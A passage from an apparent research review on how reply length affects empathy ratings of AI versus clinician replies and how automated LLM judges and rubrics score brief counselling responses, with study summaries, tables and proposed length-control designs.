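Most of the drop in ChatGPT's lead comes in the longest quarter of physician answers. This drop may overstate the effect of length, because a physician who takes the time to write 150 words has probably also thought harder about the question. But the longest quarter starts at only about 62 words, and its answers were still shorter on average than ChatGPT's, so a closer match in length might have narrowed the lead further.

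ChatGPT still led when compared with the longest physician answers (95% confidence interval 54% to 69%), so Quartz went beyond the evidence when it later wrote that the chatbot's advantage "came from the length of its responses". Ayers and colleagues say only that raters could have mistaken length for empathy. They also acknowledge that the raters were co-authors of the study, which could have biased the ratings.

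In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians received more negative ratings than replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every area except referencing.

### The length control in the couple-therapy study

*When ELIZA meets therapists* compared ChatGPT's replies to vignettes about couples with replies by thirteen experts, most of them psychologists, who knew they were competing with ChatGPT. The experts had a month and no word limit, so time pressure and instructions to be brief can't explain why ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long. The experts then voted for the best human reply to each of 18 vignettes, and the research team picked ChatGPT's best reply to each.

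A panel of 830 Americans rated the replies from 1 to 7 on five items, including whether the therapist understood the speaker and seemed caring, so totals could range from 5 to 35. ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.72 and the therapists' averaged 26.12, which the researchers report as a large difference (d = 1.63, where d is the difference divided by a standard deviation).

A gap of 1.6 points on this scale is only about a third of a point per item. For it to equal 1.63 standard deviations, the standard deviation would have to be about one point. But the researchers' own model predicts a standard deviation of about three points for ratings of the same kind of reply. The difference would then be roughly half a standard deviation, close to what other studies of AI empathy have found.

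The researchers never controlled for length in the panel's ratings. They did so elsewhere, first in counts of word classes. ChatGPT used 2.56 times as many nouns as the therapists, and still used 1.31 times as many after they adjusted for length. It also used more adjectives, but similar numbers of verbs, adverbs and pronouns. The researchers suggest that the extra nouns and adjectives gave more context, which may have led the panel to rate ChatGPT higher.

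The researchers later used the control again, on scores from software that estimated how empathic, connecting or culturally competent each reply was. ChatGPT's lead on empathy fell from 0.75 standard deviations to 0.25, but the interval around 0.25 ran from −0.73 to 1.18, which includes both a reversal and a larger lead than before. The analysis adjusted for length and five word classes at once with only 36 replies. Because longer replies usually contain more words of every class, it can't separate the effect of length from the effects of the word classes.

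The panel result therefore includes any effect of length. People liked ChatGPT's replies slightly better as written, but the result doesn't show that they would have liked them better at the same length. A reader who sees "after controlling for length" in the article could easily think that it does. The researchers have published their data, so someone could still adjust the ratings for length, though with 18 pairs of replies the estimate would have a wide margin of error.

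### Models against longer human replies

Two studies come closer to an equal-length comparison, and the models kept their lead in both.

For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) hired people with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The human writers had no word limit, while three models had a limit of 150 words, which GPT-4 Turbo often exceeded. The human replies were as long as the models' or longer, which is unusual for such comparisons.

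In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) used 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs. They told three chatbots to keep their answers to 125 words, the average for the physicians who had answered the same questions. The answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were roughly that length, but Claude's were not. Six oncology and palliative care physicians rated the unlabelled answers.

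| Study and model | Human words | Model words | Human empathy rating | Model empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gueorguieva: GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 234 | 3.71 | 4.18 |
| Gueorguieva: Llama 3.1 | 234 | 147 | 3.71 | 4.14 |
| Gueorguieva: Qwen2.5 | 234 | 166 | 3.71 | 4.20 |
| Chen: GPT-3.5 | 125 | 136 | 2.43 | 3.17 |
| Chen: GPT-4 | 125 | 140 | 2.43 | 3.28 |
| Chen: Claude | 125 | 198 | 2.43 | 3.62 |

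Llama's result is the hardest to explain by length, because its replies were more than a third shorter than the human ones and still scored higher. The three models led by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 0.54 from 19 earlier comparisons, so the lead was only a little smaller than usual, even though the human writers no longer had the usual disadvantage of shorter replies. Differences in posts, raters and models could easily account for that small drop.

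The cancer study is more compatible with an effect of length. In Ayers and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 wrote four times as much as physicians and led them by 1.50 points on empathy. In the cancer study, it wrote about 9% more and led by 0.74 points, about half as much. Both studies took questions from the same forum and used 5-point scales, but the specific questions, the raters and the wording of the scales differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the original lead was due to length.

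Replies matched on average length can also differ in how much their lengths vary, and this can affect the average rating. Chen and colleagues' confidence intervals imply that the physicians' answers varied far more in length than GPT-4's. Suppose that a 20-word answer earns an empathy rating of 2.0, a 125-word answer 3.0 and a 230-word answer 3.2, whoever writes it. A physician who writes 20 words half the time and 230 the other half averages 125 words and a rating of 2.6. A chatbot that always writes 125 words gets 3.0. Its 0.4-point lead comes entirely from the difference in how much the lengths vary. Some of the lead in the cancer study may have arisen this way.

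*Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) avoided this problem by asking ChatGPT to match the approximate word count of each human reply. But the study examined whether people could recognise the chatbot's replies and would trust a chatbot, not how empathic the replies seemed.

### Where extra length stops helping

The cancer example assumed that extra words help a short reply more than a long one, and there is some evidence for this. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's averaged 1,471. Raters were more satisfied with longer clinician replies (standardised coefficient 0.23), but the link between length and satisfaction was weaker for AI replies and not statistically significant (0.10). The difference between the coefficients could be due to chance,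 since each is based on only about 200 assessments.

*SENSE-7* (2025), a study of sustained conversations between people and AI, had a similar result. The AI's replies varied widely in length, averaging 1,369 characters with a standard deviation of 621. Across 695 conversations, reply length had no significant effect on how empathic people found the AI, either turn by turn or over the whole conversation. But nearly all of these replies were long by a therapist's standards. The result suggests that lengthening a model's replies from 200 words to 300 does little for perceived empathy, but it doesn't show how much a therapist would gain by going from 7 words to 45.

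Chen and colleagues found that longer answers tended to get higher empathy ratings when physicians or Claude wrote them, but not when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. The two GPT models had kept close to the word limit, so their answers may have varied too little in length to show a link.

None of these findings comes from an experiment that changed length alone. *Empathy AI in healthcare* nevertheless advises developers to "offer thorough responses" because length predicted compassion ratings. If the longer replies scored well because of what they contained, padding a reply may not make it seem more compassionate.

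### Effort and supportive content

Raters might take length as a sign of effort. They might also respond to the reassurance, advice and understanding that a longer reply has room for.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, examined 65 pairs of answers from Ayers and colleagues' study. Eleven trained students, who didn't know that any came from a chatbot, rated each answer for 13 features on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). ChatGPT's answers scored higher than the physicians' on ten of the features.

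| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| Personalised, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Validates emotion or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Reassures | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed. The coders couldn't see how long a physician spent typing, so they must have inferred hurry from the text, and a 17-word answer seems hurried almost by definition. This fits the idea that brevity signals a lack of effort. But ChatGPT's answers also contained more of what most people would call support. The coders had to consider both how often and how strongly each feature appeared, and a longer answer has more room for repetition. Ruben and colleagues didn't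 adjust for length, so their figures can't show whether ChatGPT was more supportive per word.

In the same study, 1,454 online participants each read one question and one answer, imagining they had asked the question. They again rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathic than physicians', by 0.56 standard deviations. The coded features together explained 62% of the variation in empathy ratings for physicians' answers and 22% for ChatGPT's. Physicians' answers with an unhurried tone also tended to show validation, reassurance and listening. People who write longer answers usually add warmth too, so the effects of length and warmth are hard to separate.

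In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a painful event, chose whether to get a response from a person or from ChatGPT, and then rated how much effort it had taken and how empathic it was. They thought ChatGPT's responses had taken more effort, even though they knew which they were reading. In the second of four studies, each extra point of perceived effort on a 5-point scale was associated with an empathy rating 0.80 points higher on a 7-point scale. The link was stronger for human responses (1.00) than for ChatGPT's (0.59).

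The association is strong, but the same person gave both ratings within moments of each other, and someone who is moved by a response may assume that its writer tried hard. Wenger and colleagues' main analyses also leave out length, so they support the claim that replies seem more empathic when they look more effortful, but not the claim that longer replies look more effortful.

ChatGPT's lead on empathy was 0.83 points in that study but 0.18 in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), which used better human responses. Some came from crisis-line volunteers, and others from members of the public whom judges had selected partly for the detail in their responses. Careful human writing seems to close much of the gap, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from writing more.

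Gueorguieva and colleagues provide the best evidence that content matters apart from length. They marked every phrase that did one of ten supportive things, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing or giving advice. The human replies averaged 12.2 of these phrases in 234 words, or 5.2 per 100 words. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 6.8 per 100 words, Llama 7.1 and Qwen 6.6. The models used more of these phrases per word, which may explain how Llama scored higher with shorter replies.

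The models' replies largely followed a formula. A typical one paraphrased the post and validated the writer's feelings, then gave advice and information. One such pattern fitted about 90% of the models' replies and 61% of the human ones. Each rater in such a study sees a formula a few times at most, and a client who gets the same kind of reply forty times in a session may like it less.

### When longer replies deserve their ratings

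Raters who prefer a longer reply aren't necessarily biased. One person on r/AskDocs had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician thought the person would be fine, said to flush the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT explained how to flush the eye, said to do it for at least 15 minutes and described which symptoms would need urgent care. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, and the extra instructions seem a good reason to prefer it.

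Other examples in Ayers and colleagues' article are less clear. Asked about a head injury, a physician gave a plain list of warning signs. The three raters scored it slightly higher than ChatGPT's much longer answer for quality of information (4.67 to 4.33) but much lower for empathy (2.33 to 4.67), and all three preferred ChatGPT's answer. Asked about a lingering cough, a physician briefly suggested mild asthma and an inhaler, while ChatGPT wrote at length about fluids and humidifiers. Two of the three raters preferred the physician's reply.

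Physicians also outperformed ChatGPT overall in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medication, although their replies had a median of 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186. But the raters correctly identified 209 of ChatGPT's 210 replies, which may have lowered its scores. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that the AI's lead over crisis-line volunteers fell from 0.83 to 0.38 points when readers knew who had written each reply. Length could therefore lower a model's scores if it reveals that a model wrote the reply. In the couple-therapy study, however, the panel identified ChatGPT's replies only 51% of the time, even though they were nearly twice as long.

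The argument that raters prefer longer replies because they are better is weaker in therapy than on a medical forum, because a therapist can follow up. Ruben and colleagues excluded answers that asked for more information, because these implied that the conversation had continued. That made sense for their study, but it removed the kind of short reply that therapists rely on most.

Researchers could test for a bias towards length by showing one group of raters a reply, a second group the same reply padded with words that add nothing, and a third group the reply with useful additions. If the padded version scored higher than the original, the raters would be rewarding length itself. Higher scores for only the version with useful additions would be easier to justify.

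## How automated judges score short replies

In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) had experts with psychiatric training rate ten replies to each of 1,000 client messages, which took roughly 80 to 170 hours, and then had four language models do the same task. Automated judges are attractive because they are cheaper and faster, but one that scores short replies too low will repeat that error across thousands of ratings.

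An automated judge is a language model given a prompt with the client's message, the reply, a list of criteria and usually a description of what each score means. It returns a number for each criterion. Some researchers instead show the judge two replies and ask which is better.

Longer replies can score higher because the judge favors length regardless of the criteria, or because the criteria require content that takes more words to provide. A better judge can fix the first problem but not the second.

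The rubric that Badawi and colleagues used tends to give short replies low scores. To get 5 out of 5, a reply needs "specific, actionable steps" for guidance and "rich detail" for informativeness. For empathy, a "brief acknowledgment" gets a 2. A human or automated judge following the rubric would therefore give a counsellor who says "that sounds hard" about 2 for empathy and 1 for guidance and informativeness. That may be reasonable for the one-off messages in the study, but it would be a poor way to score a reply in the middle of a session.

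### How a rubric rewards length

Six judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) marked written answers against lists of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.60 for every judge. This is probably because answers that met more criteria also tended to be longer, rather than because the judges preferred length. Two models wrote the answers, one averaging about 520 characters and the other about 230, and their mean scores were almost identical (0.868 and 0.875). This evidence isn't conclusive, because a small bonus for length could have offset slightly worse answers from the wordier model.

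In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer responses did better on criteria that required something to be present, but not on criteria that required something to be absent. A counselling rubric that lists only things to include will therefore tend to favour long replies. If the rubric also had criteria such as "does not interrupt the client" or "gives no unrequested advice", a long reply could lose points for what it includes.

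Automated judges differ in whether they favor longer answers for their length alone. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no such preference among 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of general questions for chatbots. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred answers with added filler, Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. Neither study involved therapy, so a judge that did well in them could still undervalue a short therapeutic reply such as "I see".

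### Qi's test of minimal responses

Qi tested how an automated judge scores short replies, using a rubric from *CPsyCoun* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a framework for generating and evaluating Chinese counselling dialogues. The judge scores each reply for comprehensiveness (0 to 2), professionalism (0 to 3), authenticity (0 to 3) and safety (0 to 1). Qi averaged the four scores, so the highest possible score is 2.25.

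GLM-4, one of the five models Zhang and colleagues compared, scored highest on comprehensiveness, largely because it kept summarising the earlier conversation. They also observed that too much content tended to lower authenticity, so one might expect the authenticity score to protect short replies from being marked down for covering less.

Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used this rubric to score GPT-5.4's replies at the 584 moments in Chinese and Japanese dialogues where counsellors had given a minimal response. They scored replies written with and without the instruction to prefer minimal responses, and also rated interruption risk. Qi ran a similar test with another model at 299 moments in English dialogues.

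| Chinese moments | GPT-5.4, general prompt | GPT-5.4, told to prefer minimal responses | Human counsellors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal responses | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| Average length | 132 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Comprehensiveness (max 2) | 2.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Professionalism (max 3) | 2.96 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Authenticity (max 3) | 2.97 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety (max 1) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Overall quality (max 2.25) | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
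| Interruption risk (max 5) | 3.62 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Qi gives no unit for the average lengths, but they are almost certainly in characters, the unit that defined a short reply in Chinese.

With the general prompt, GPT-5.4 got nearly full marks for quality. The human counsellors got about a fifth of the available marks, and more than half of the marks they got were for safety. The judges scored the counsellors low even for authenticity, giving their replies 0.59 out of 3, compared with 2.97 for a language model's paragraphs.

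In both Japanese and English, models instructed to prefer minimal responses received quality scores close to those of human counsellors. In Japanese, GPT-5.4's score fell from 2.12 to 0.63 with the instruction, and the counsellors scored 0.52. In English, the score of Llama 3, a small open-weight model, fell from 1.98 to 0.73, and the counsellors scored 0.68.

#### One model with two prompts

Comparing GPT-5.4 with itself is more informative about the scoring than comparing it with the counsellors, because only the instruction changed while the model, moments, judges and rubric stayed the same. When Qi asked GPT-5.4 to be brief, its quality score fell by four-fifths, although the model was no less capable. A judge's preference for text by a related model can't explain the drop, since GPT-5.4 wrote both sets of replies. Its scores were similar to the counsellors' when it wrote like them, so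 their low scores probably had little to do with their being human.

Qi picked the moments by hand, then used the same two models that judged the replies to check that the moments were suitable for the test. The low scores are therefore more likely to come from the rubric than from a general bias in these models towards longer counsellor replies.

Comprehensiveness directly accounts for only about a quarter of the drop in GPT-5.4's Chinese score, and professionalism and authenticity account for nearly all the rest. Zhang and colleagues associate professionalism with the use of psychological methods, and authenticity with emotional interaction between counsellor and client. Both are hard to see in a reply like "mm-hm", even when it is the professional response. A low score on one criterion may also have lowered the others. Either way, removing the comprehensiveness criterion would probably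 not be enough to make the rubric fair to minimal responses.

The judges did not score replies on length alone. MindChat, a Chinese mental health model, averaged 58 characters per reply and scored 1.04 for quality. Qwen3-8B, a small general model instructed to prefer minimal responses, averaged 24 characters and scored 1.07.

#### Limits of the test

The content of GPT-5.4's replies changed along with their length. Its paragraphs presumably contained reflections, reassurance and questions that "mm-hm" does not, so the drop of 1.82 points measures the combined effect of all of these on the rubric score, not the effect of 124 extra characters alone.

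The test used only moments when a counsellor had been brief, so it shows that the rubric can penalise a suitable short reply, but not how often this would happen in a whole session. At other moments, such as after a direct question from the client, a low score for "mm-hm" would be correct.

The judges saw all the replies to a given moment together, which may have made the short ones look worse than they would have alone. The interruption scores also need caution because the judges could see what the client said next. In these conversations the client usually went on talking, which makes almost any long reply look like an interruption. Quality and interruption risk correlated strongly across models and languages (0.89), but both are automated scores that no client or counselling expert confirmed.

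#### The effect on a whole session

Zhang and colleagues score a conversation by averaging the scores of its turns, so every minimal response lowers the average. Suppose a counsellor's minimal responses each score 0.46 and their other turns score 2.0. Qi found that minimal responses make up about 21% of turns face to face and 4% to 5% in text. At those rates, the counsellor would average about 1.68 face to face and 1.93 in text, while a model that never gave a minimal response and otherwise did equally well would average 2.0. The penalty is substantial for speech but small for text. Under the MITI, an "okay" gets no credit but doesn't lower the summary scores.

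Scores like these could also influence how developers train models. Qi searched four collections of model-written counselling dialogues and found 74 minimal responses in about 911,000 counsellor turns. Two Chinese models trained on model-written dialogues almost never gave a minimal response in the test, while one trained on human counselling did so 13% of the time. A developer who used this rubric to select training dialogues, or to decide whether a prompt for brevity had worked, would probably reject the shorter replies.

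### How well judges agree with experts

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by comparing its scores with those of experts. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 questions from Counsel Chat, the forum that Wang and colleagues also used. Each question had an answer from a therapist on the forum and one from each of three models. One hundred mental health professionals rated the answers without knowing who wrote them, and nine language models then rated the same answers.

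| Overall rating, 1 to 5 | Experts | Average of nine judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.73 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 4.08 | +0.80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 4.37 | +1.11 |
| Therapists | 2.60 | 4.01 | +1.41 |

Li and colleagues conclude that automated judges overrate models' answers, but the judges overrated the therapists' answers even more. The experts put Llama about 1.7 points ahead of the therapists, while the judges put it only about 0.7 points ahead. GPT-4's lead almost disappeared in the judges' scores. A study that relied on these judges would have understated the models' advantage, so automated judges don't always bias a comparison towards models.

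Li and colleagues limited answers to 250 words on both sides, but a 60-word answer could still have been judged against one of 240 words. They don't report average lengths or analyse scores by length, so the study can't show whether length affected either set of ratings.

The judges also missed most of the problems that experts found. At least two experts flagged the same 82 sentences in the therapists' answers as toxic (harmful, stigmatising or dismissive). Seven of the nine judges found none of them, and the other two found one or two. Longer replies have more room for both useful content and mistakes, so a judge that credits the content and overlooks the mistakes will tend to favour longer replies.

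Badawi and colleagues compared four automated judges' scores with experts' scores on each criterion. The judges' average scores ranged from 0.14 points below the experts' to 0.82 points above, and the judges overscored empathy the most, by 0.58 to 0.82 points. The researchers also averaged each reply source's scores over all the conversations and calculated intraclass correlations to test whether the judges ranked the sources in the same order as the experts. These correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 for guidance and informativeness, but from 0.26 to 0.73 for safety and relevance.

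An automated judge can rank models well on average and still be unreliable on a single reply. The informativeness scores Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave averaged only 0.10 points below the experts', but its scores on individual replies typically differed from theirs by about 0.9 points on the 5-point scale.

The judges ranked models most reliably on guidance and informativeness, the criteria on which short replies are least likely to score well. Agreement between the judges and experts doesn't reveal this problem, because both used the same rubric. If both follow an instruction to give a brief acknowledgment 2 out of 5, they will agree perfectly, and both will mark down a counsellor who rightly let the client keep talking. To test whether the rubric is fair to short replies, researchers need experts to judge the replies without it.

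Badawi and colleagues don't analyse length either. They have released the replies and ratings, so other researchers could check whether the gap between judges and experts grows as replies get longer.

### Testing a judge with padded replies

Researchers can test their own judge before relying on it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) provide a design that is easy to adapt in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They show the judge pairs of answers in which one is known to be better and ask it to choose. They then pad one answer with words that add nothing and ask again.

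One test pads the worse answer, and another pads the better answer. A judge biased toward padding may switch to the worse answer once it is longer, but padding the better answer would only reinforce its original choice. A judge biased against padding makes mistakes only when the better answer is padded. Either test alone could therefore miss one of these biases.

A judge may also change its verdict for no reason, so Lukassen and colleagues send each original pair twice and subtract the changes that occur anyway:

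excess = share of verdicts that change after padding − share that change when the same pair is sent again

If padding changes 24 of 200 verdicts and repetition alone changes 8, the excess is 12% − 4% = 8 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 5 points. They also vary which answer comes first, because some judges favour answers in a particular position.

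Researchers can test a judge that scores one reply at a time by using the three-version test suggested earlier for human raters, with the padding and the useful addition about equally long. The table shows invented results for two judges.

| Average score, 1 to 5 | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| With padding | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| With a useful addition | 3.7 | 3.7 |

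Both judges score the reply with the useful addition half a point higher than the original. Padding doesn't raise Judge A's score, but it raises Judge B's by 0.4 points, so most of Judge B's increase for the useful addition may be due to length.

The test should use the same judge, prompt and rubric as the study, and a clinician should check that the padding adds nothing. The replies, before and after padding, should also be similar in length to those in the study. If clinicians average 10 words and the model averages 45, lengthening 100-word replies to 120 provides little evidence about how length affects that comparison.

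Padding replies to test a judge for length bias works less well when the replies are minimal. "Okay, I'm listening, take your time" is longer than "Okay", but it is also warmer, so it may deserve a higher score. For these replies, researchers need a separate set of moments at which clinicians, working without the rubric, agree that a short reply is better than a long one. They also need moments at which clinicians prefer the long reply, because otherwise a judge that always chose the shorter one would pass.

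If padding doesn't raise a judge's scores, but the judge still scores the long reply higher even when a short one would be better, the problem is probably in its rubric. Length-controlled win rates wouldn't fix this, because they statistically adjust the judge's preferences for length without helping it identify when a short reply is better. Researchers could add a criterion for leaving the client room to speak, or have the judge score a longer stretch of conversation instead of one turn, and then repeat the test.

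## Controlling length in the study design

Researchers can control length by limiting how much the model writes, allowing clinicians to write longer replies, or choosing and editing replies afterwards, but every method changes something besides length.

### A word limit in the prompt

The simplest control is an instruction such as "reply in at most 40 words". This tests how well the model does when told to be brief, which is useful to know because a clinic could give the same instruction.

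Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, tested a limit on reply length in whole conversations. Twelve models each played the clinician in 50 text sessions with a simulated patient, and an automated judge scored every session from 1 to 6. The models averaged more than ten sentences per turn. When the researchers told them to write fewer than four, the average score and the worst model's score rose, but the best model's score fell.

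They repeated the test with a judge instructed to mark down sessions with many long turns.

| Score from the judge that penalises long turns | No limit | Limit of about four sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.21 | 3.69 |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.20 | 3.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.06 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.07 | 2.88 |
| Average of all 12 models | 2.78 | 3.31 |

The average is higher partly because the limit prevents the long turns that the judge penalises. The ranking also changed. GLM-4.6 dropped from second place to seventh, so models evidently differ in how well they cope with a limit. A comparison that imposes one therefore tests skill at both brief writing and counselling. The study included no human clinicians, so it can't show how a limit would change the gap between them and the models.

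Models also don't always keep to a requested length, as Claude's overlong answers in the cancer study showed. According to *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026), a numerical target works better than "briefly" or "concisely", and a maximum works better than a minimum. Small changes in phrasing can also affect length. In an example from *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini kept to a target of five words but wrote four when the target came near the end of the instruction. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that three small models made larger errors as the requested length grew, and that one of them kept to word limits better than token limits. Researchers should therefore set the limit as a word count, test the wording on a few dozen turns and count the words in the replies.

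When some replies exceed the requested length, it makes sense for therapy studies to keep them and to group all replies by requested length rather than actual length. A model probably exceeds the target most often when the client has said something complicated, so dropping the long replies would leave mostly the easier moments. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) groups replies by requested length. At a target of 800 characters, one version of the model wrote a median of 620 characters and another wrote 1,062, but both stayed in the 800-character group.

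### Permission to give a minimal response

A model with a 40-word limit may still write 40 words where a clinician would say "okay". Researchers can add a line to the prompt saying that a minimal response is acceptable, then check whether the model gives one when appropriate.

Allowing a model to give minimal responses may not be enough to make it do so. GPT-5.4 nearly always followed Qi's instruction to prefer minimal responses, but Qwen3-8B gave one at only 24% of the chosen moments, and a Llama model adapted for Japanese did so at 35%. In the English transcripts, trailing hyphens sometimes marked where the client had broken off, which may have made the task easier. Researchers who replay transcripts should remove marks like these if they want to test the model's timing.

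A model can also fail in the opposite way by saying "hmm" to everything, which Qi warns could feel mechanical or irritating. Counting minimal responses won't necessarily reveal bad timing. Suppose a clinician gives 30 minimal responses in 100 turns and the model also gives 30, but only 12 of them come at the same points. Placing the model's 30 responses at random would produce about 9 matches, so the model matches the clinician's frequency, but its timing is only slightly closer to the clinician's than chance. The clinician's timing isn't always right either, so other clinicians should judge a sample of the turns where the two differ.

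### A limit drawn from the clinician's own turns

A single word limit for every turn can match the total number of words and still favour the model. The therapist in the earlier ten-turn example averaged 12 words per turn but said only one word in half of them. A model that writes 12 words every turn reaches the same total but has room for a reflection in all ten turns, while the therapist has room in five at most. However, the limit also prevents the model from giving a summary as long as the therapist's 60-word turn.

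Researchers can control for length by limiting each model reply to the clinician's word count at the same point in the session, much as Nov and colleagues did for single medical replies. The limits then cover the clinician's whole range of lengths, and the comparison tests who gives the better reply within the same length at the same point. However, a one-word limit reveals that the clinician chose to say little there, so the model doesn't have to judge for itself when to hold back.

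Shuffling the length limits removes that hint but creates a worse problem. A one-word limit might fall where the client asks whether to go to hospital, and the model would lose points for a reply length it didn't choose. A shuffled version is mainly useful as an addition, to measure how much the timing of short turns affects the scores.

Models treat a requested word count mostly as a maximum, so a 60-word limit may produce a 35-word reply. Over a session, the model would then write less than the clinician. A range such as "50 to 60 words" also sets a lower bound, though researchers still need to check the counts.

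### The same medium and time for both sides

Instead of fixing length, researchers can give both sides the same conditions and let length vary, which controls for those conditions as a confounder.

*Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same medium for all its live sessions. Eighteen adults in Singapore played a physically inactive person in three text chats of about 20 minutes each. One chat was with Aimi, a coaching system built on Llama 3.3, one with a researcher who had recently trained in MI, and one with a scripted chatbot. An MI expert coded the transcripts with an earlier version of the MISC.

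| Median | Aimi | Novice human coach | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Complex reflection percentage | 66.7% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Open questions, share of all questions | 89.6% | 61.3% | 0.02 |
| Change talk, share of change and sustain talk | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.001 |
| Empathy, expert's rating (1 to 7) | 5 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Empathy, participants' rating (1 to 5) | 4 | 4 | 0.99 |

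Aimi's higher scores on the ratio and on complex reflections could easily be due to chance. The difference in change talk is harder to dismiss, and it concerns what clients said rather than what the coach did. But the participants were acting, two-thirds of them already exercised enough, the order of the sessions was not properly randomised, and one person did all the coding.

Participants' ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly. In written comments, however, one participant said that Aimi's responses sometimes "get too long" and felt redundant, and another found it annoying that the coach kept repeating his sentences. With only 18 participants, the ratings could have missed a real difference in how tiring the sessions were.

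Shenoi and colleagues don't report words per message, so the size of the length gap is unknown, but the reply times suggest the human coach had to be fairly brief. The coach's median reply took 38 seconds, compared with 4.8 seconds for Aimi. Someone who types 40 words a minute can write about 25 words in 38 seconds, with no time left to read or think. Participants also disliked the wait, and one lost interest in the conversation because of it. The slow replies may therefore have lowered the human coach's ratings while long replies lowered Aimi's.

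The study equalised the medium but not the time, and it is hard to equalise both in a live chat. Delaying the model's replies can make clients wait equally long for both, but this doesn't limit how much the model writes. Giving the human more time makes the client wait longer. Without a live client, the human can take as long as necessary. This was the case for Jha and colleagues' handcrafted transcripts, where the therapist's turns had a median of 19.6 words, compared with 10.6 in the recorded sessions.

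For spoken therapy, a computer voice could read the model's replies aloud and stop when the client interrupts. At 145 words a minute, a 45-word reply would take about 19 seconds, so the client would have plenty of time to interrupt.

Having clinicians and models both reply in text doesn't guarantee similar lengths. Scholich and colleagues found that lengths still differed when therapists typed their replies, so clinicians and models also need matching instructions.

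### Selecting human replies of matching length

Researchers can also compare only replies that happen to be about equally long, without constraining either side. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, describes a study of this kind by Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain, *Perceived Authorship and Conversational Evaluations*. They had a customised version of ChatGPT 4 write therapy dialogue about depression and anxiety, then looked for transcripts of real sessions that matched it in length, topic and complexity. Eighty-four graduate students in clinical psychology rated three excerpts of each kind for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness.

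| What the students believed | Which excerpts they rated higher |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | The model's |
| The labels, which were swapped | The model's, labelled as human |
| The labels, which were correct | The human therapists' |

The model led on all three qualities when the source was hidden, so a simple difference in length is unlikely to explain that result. Dolan gives no scores, so the size of the lead is unclear. Three excerpts are also very few, and having 84 people rate them makes the average ratings more precise without making the excerpts more representative of what therapists say.

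The main weakness of this method is that the matched clinician turns may not be representative. Suppose a clinician takes 500 turns, and only 20 are between 35 and 55 words long. Those 20 will probably be mostly summaries, explanations of the treatment and answers to direct questions. The model writes 45 words at almost any moment, including when a client has just started to cry. Matching on length would then compare the model's ordinary replies with the clinician's explanations, and the clinician might seem colder than usual.

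Selecting replies to match on length can also favor the clinicians, because those who write more may also have taken more care. Good matches may not exist. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, the average AI reply was longer than the average clinician reply by about six standard deviations of clinician reply length.

Researchers who select replies this way should report what share of the clinician's turns had a match, and what the client had just said before those turns. If only 4% of turns had a match, the result applies only to those turns.

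### Cutting replies at a fixed point

Cutting replies off at a fixed word count is easy, and it shows how much the model and the clinician each offer within that limit. This can be important in a crisis, when a client may not read to the end.

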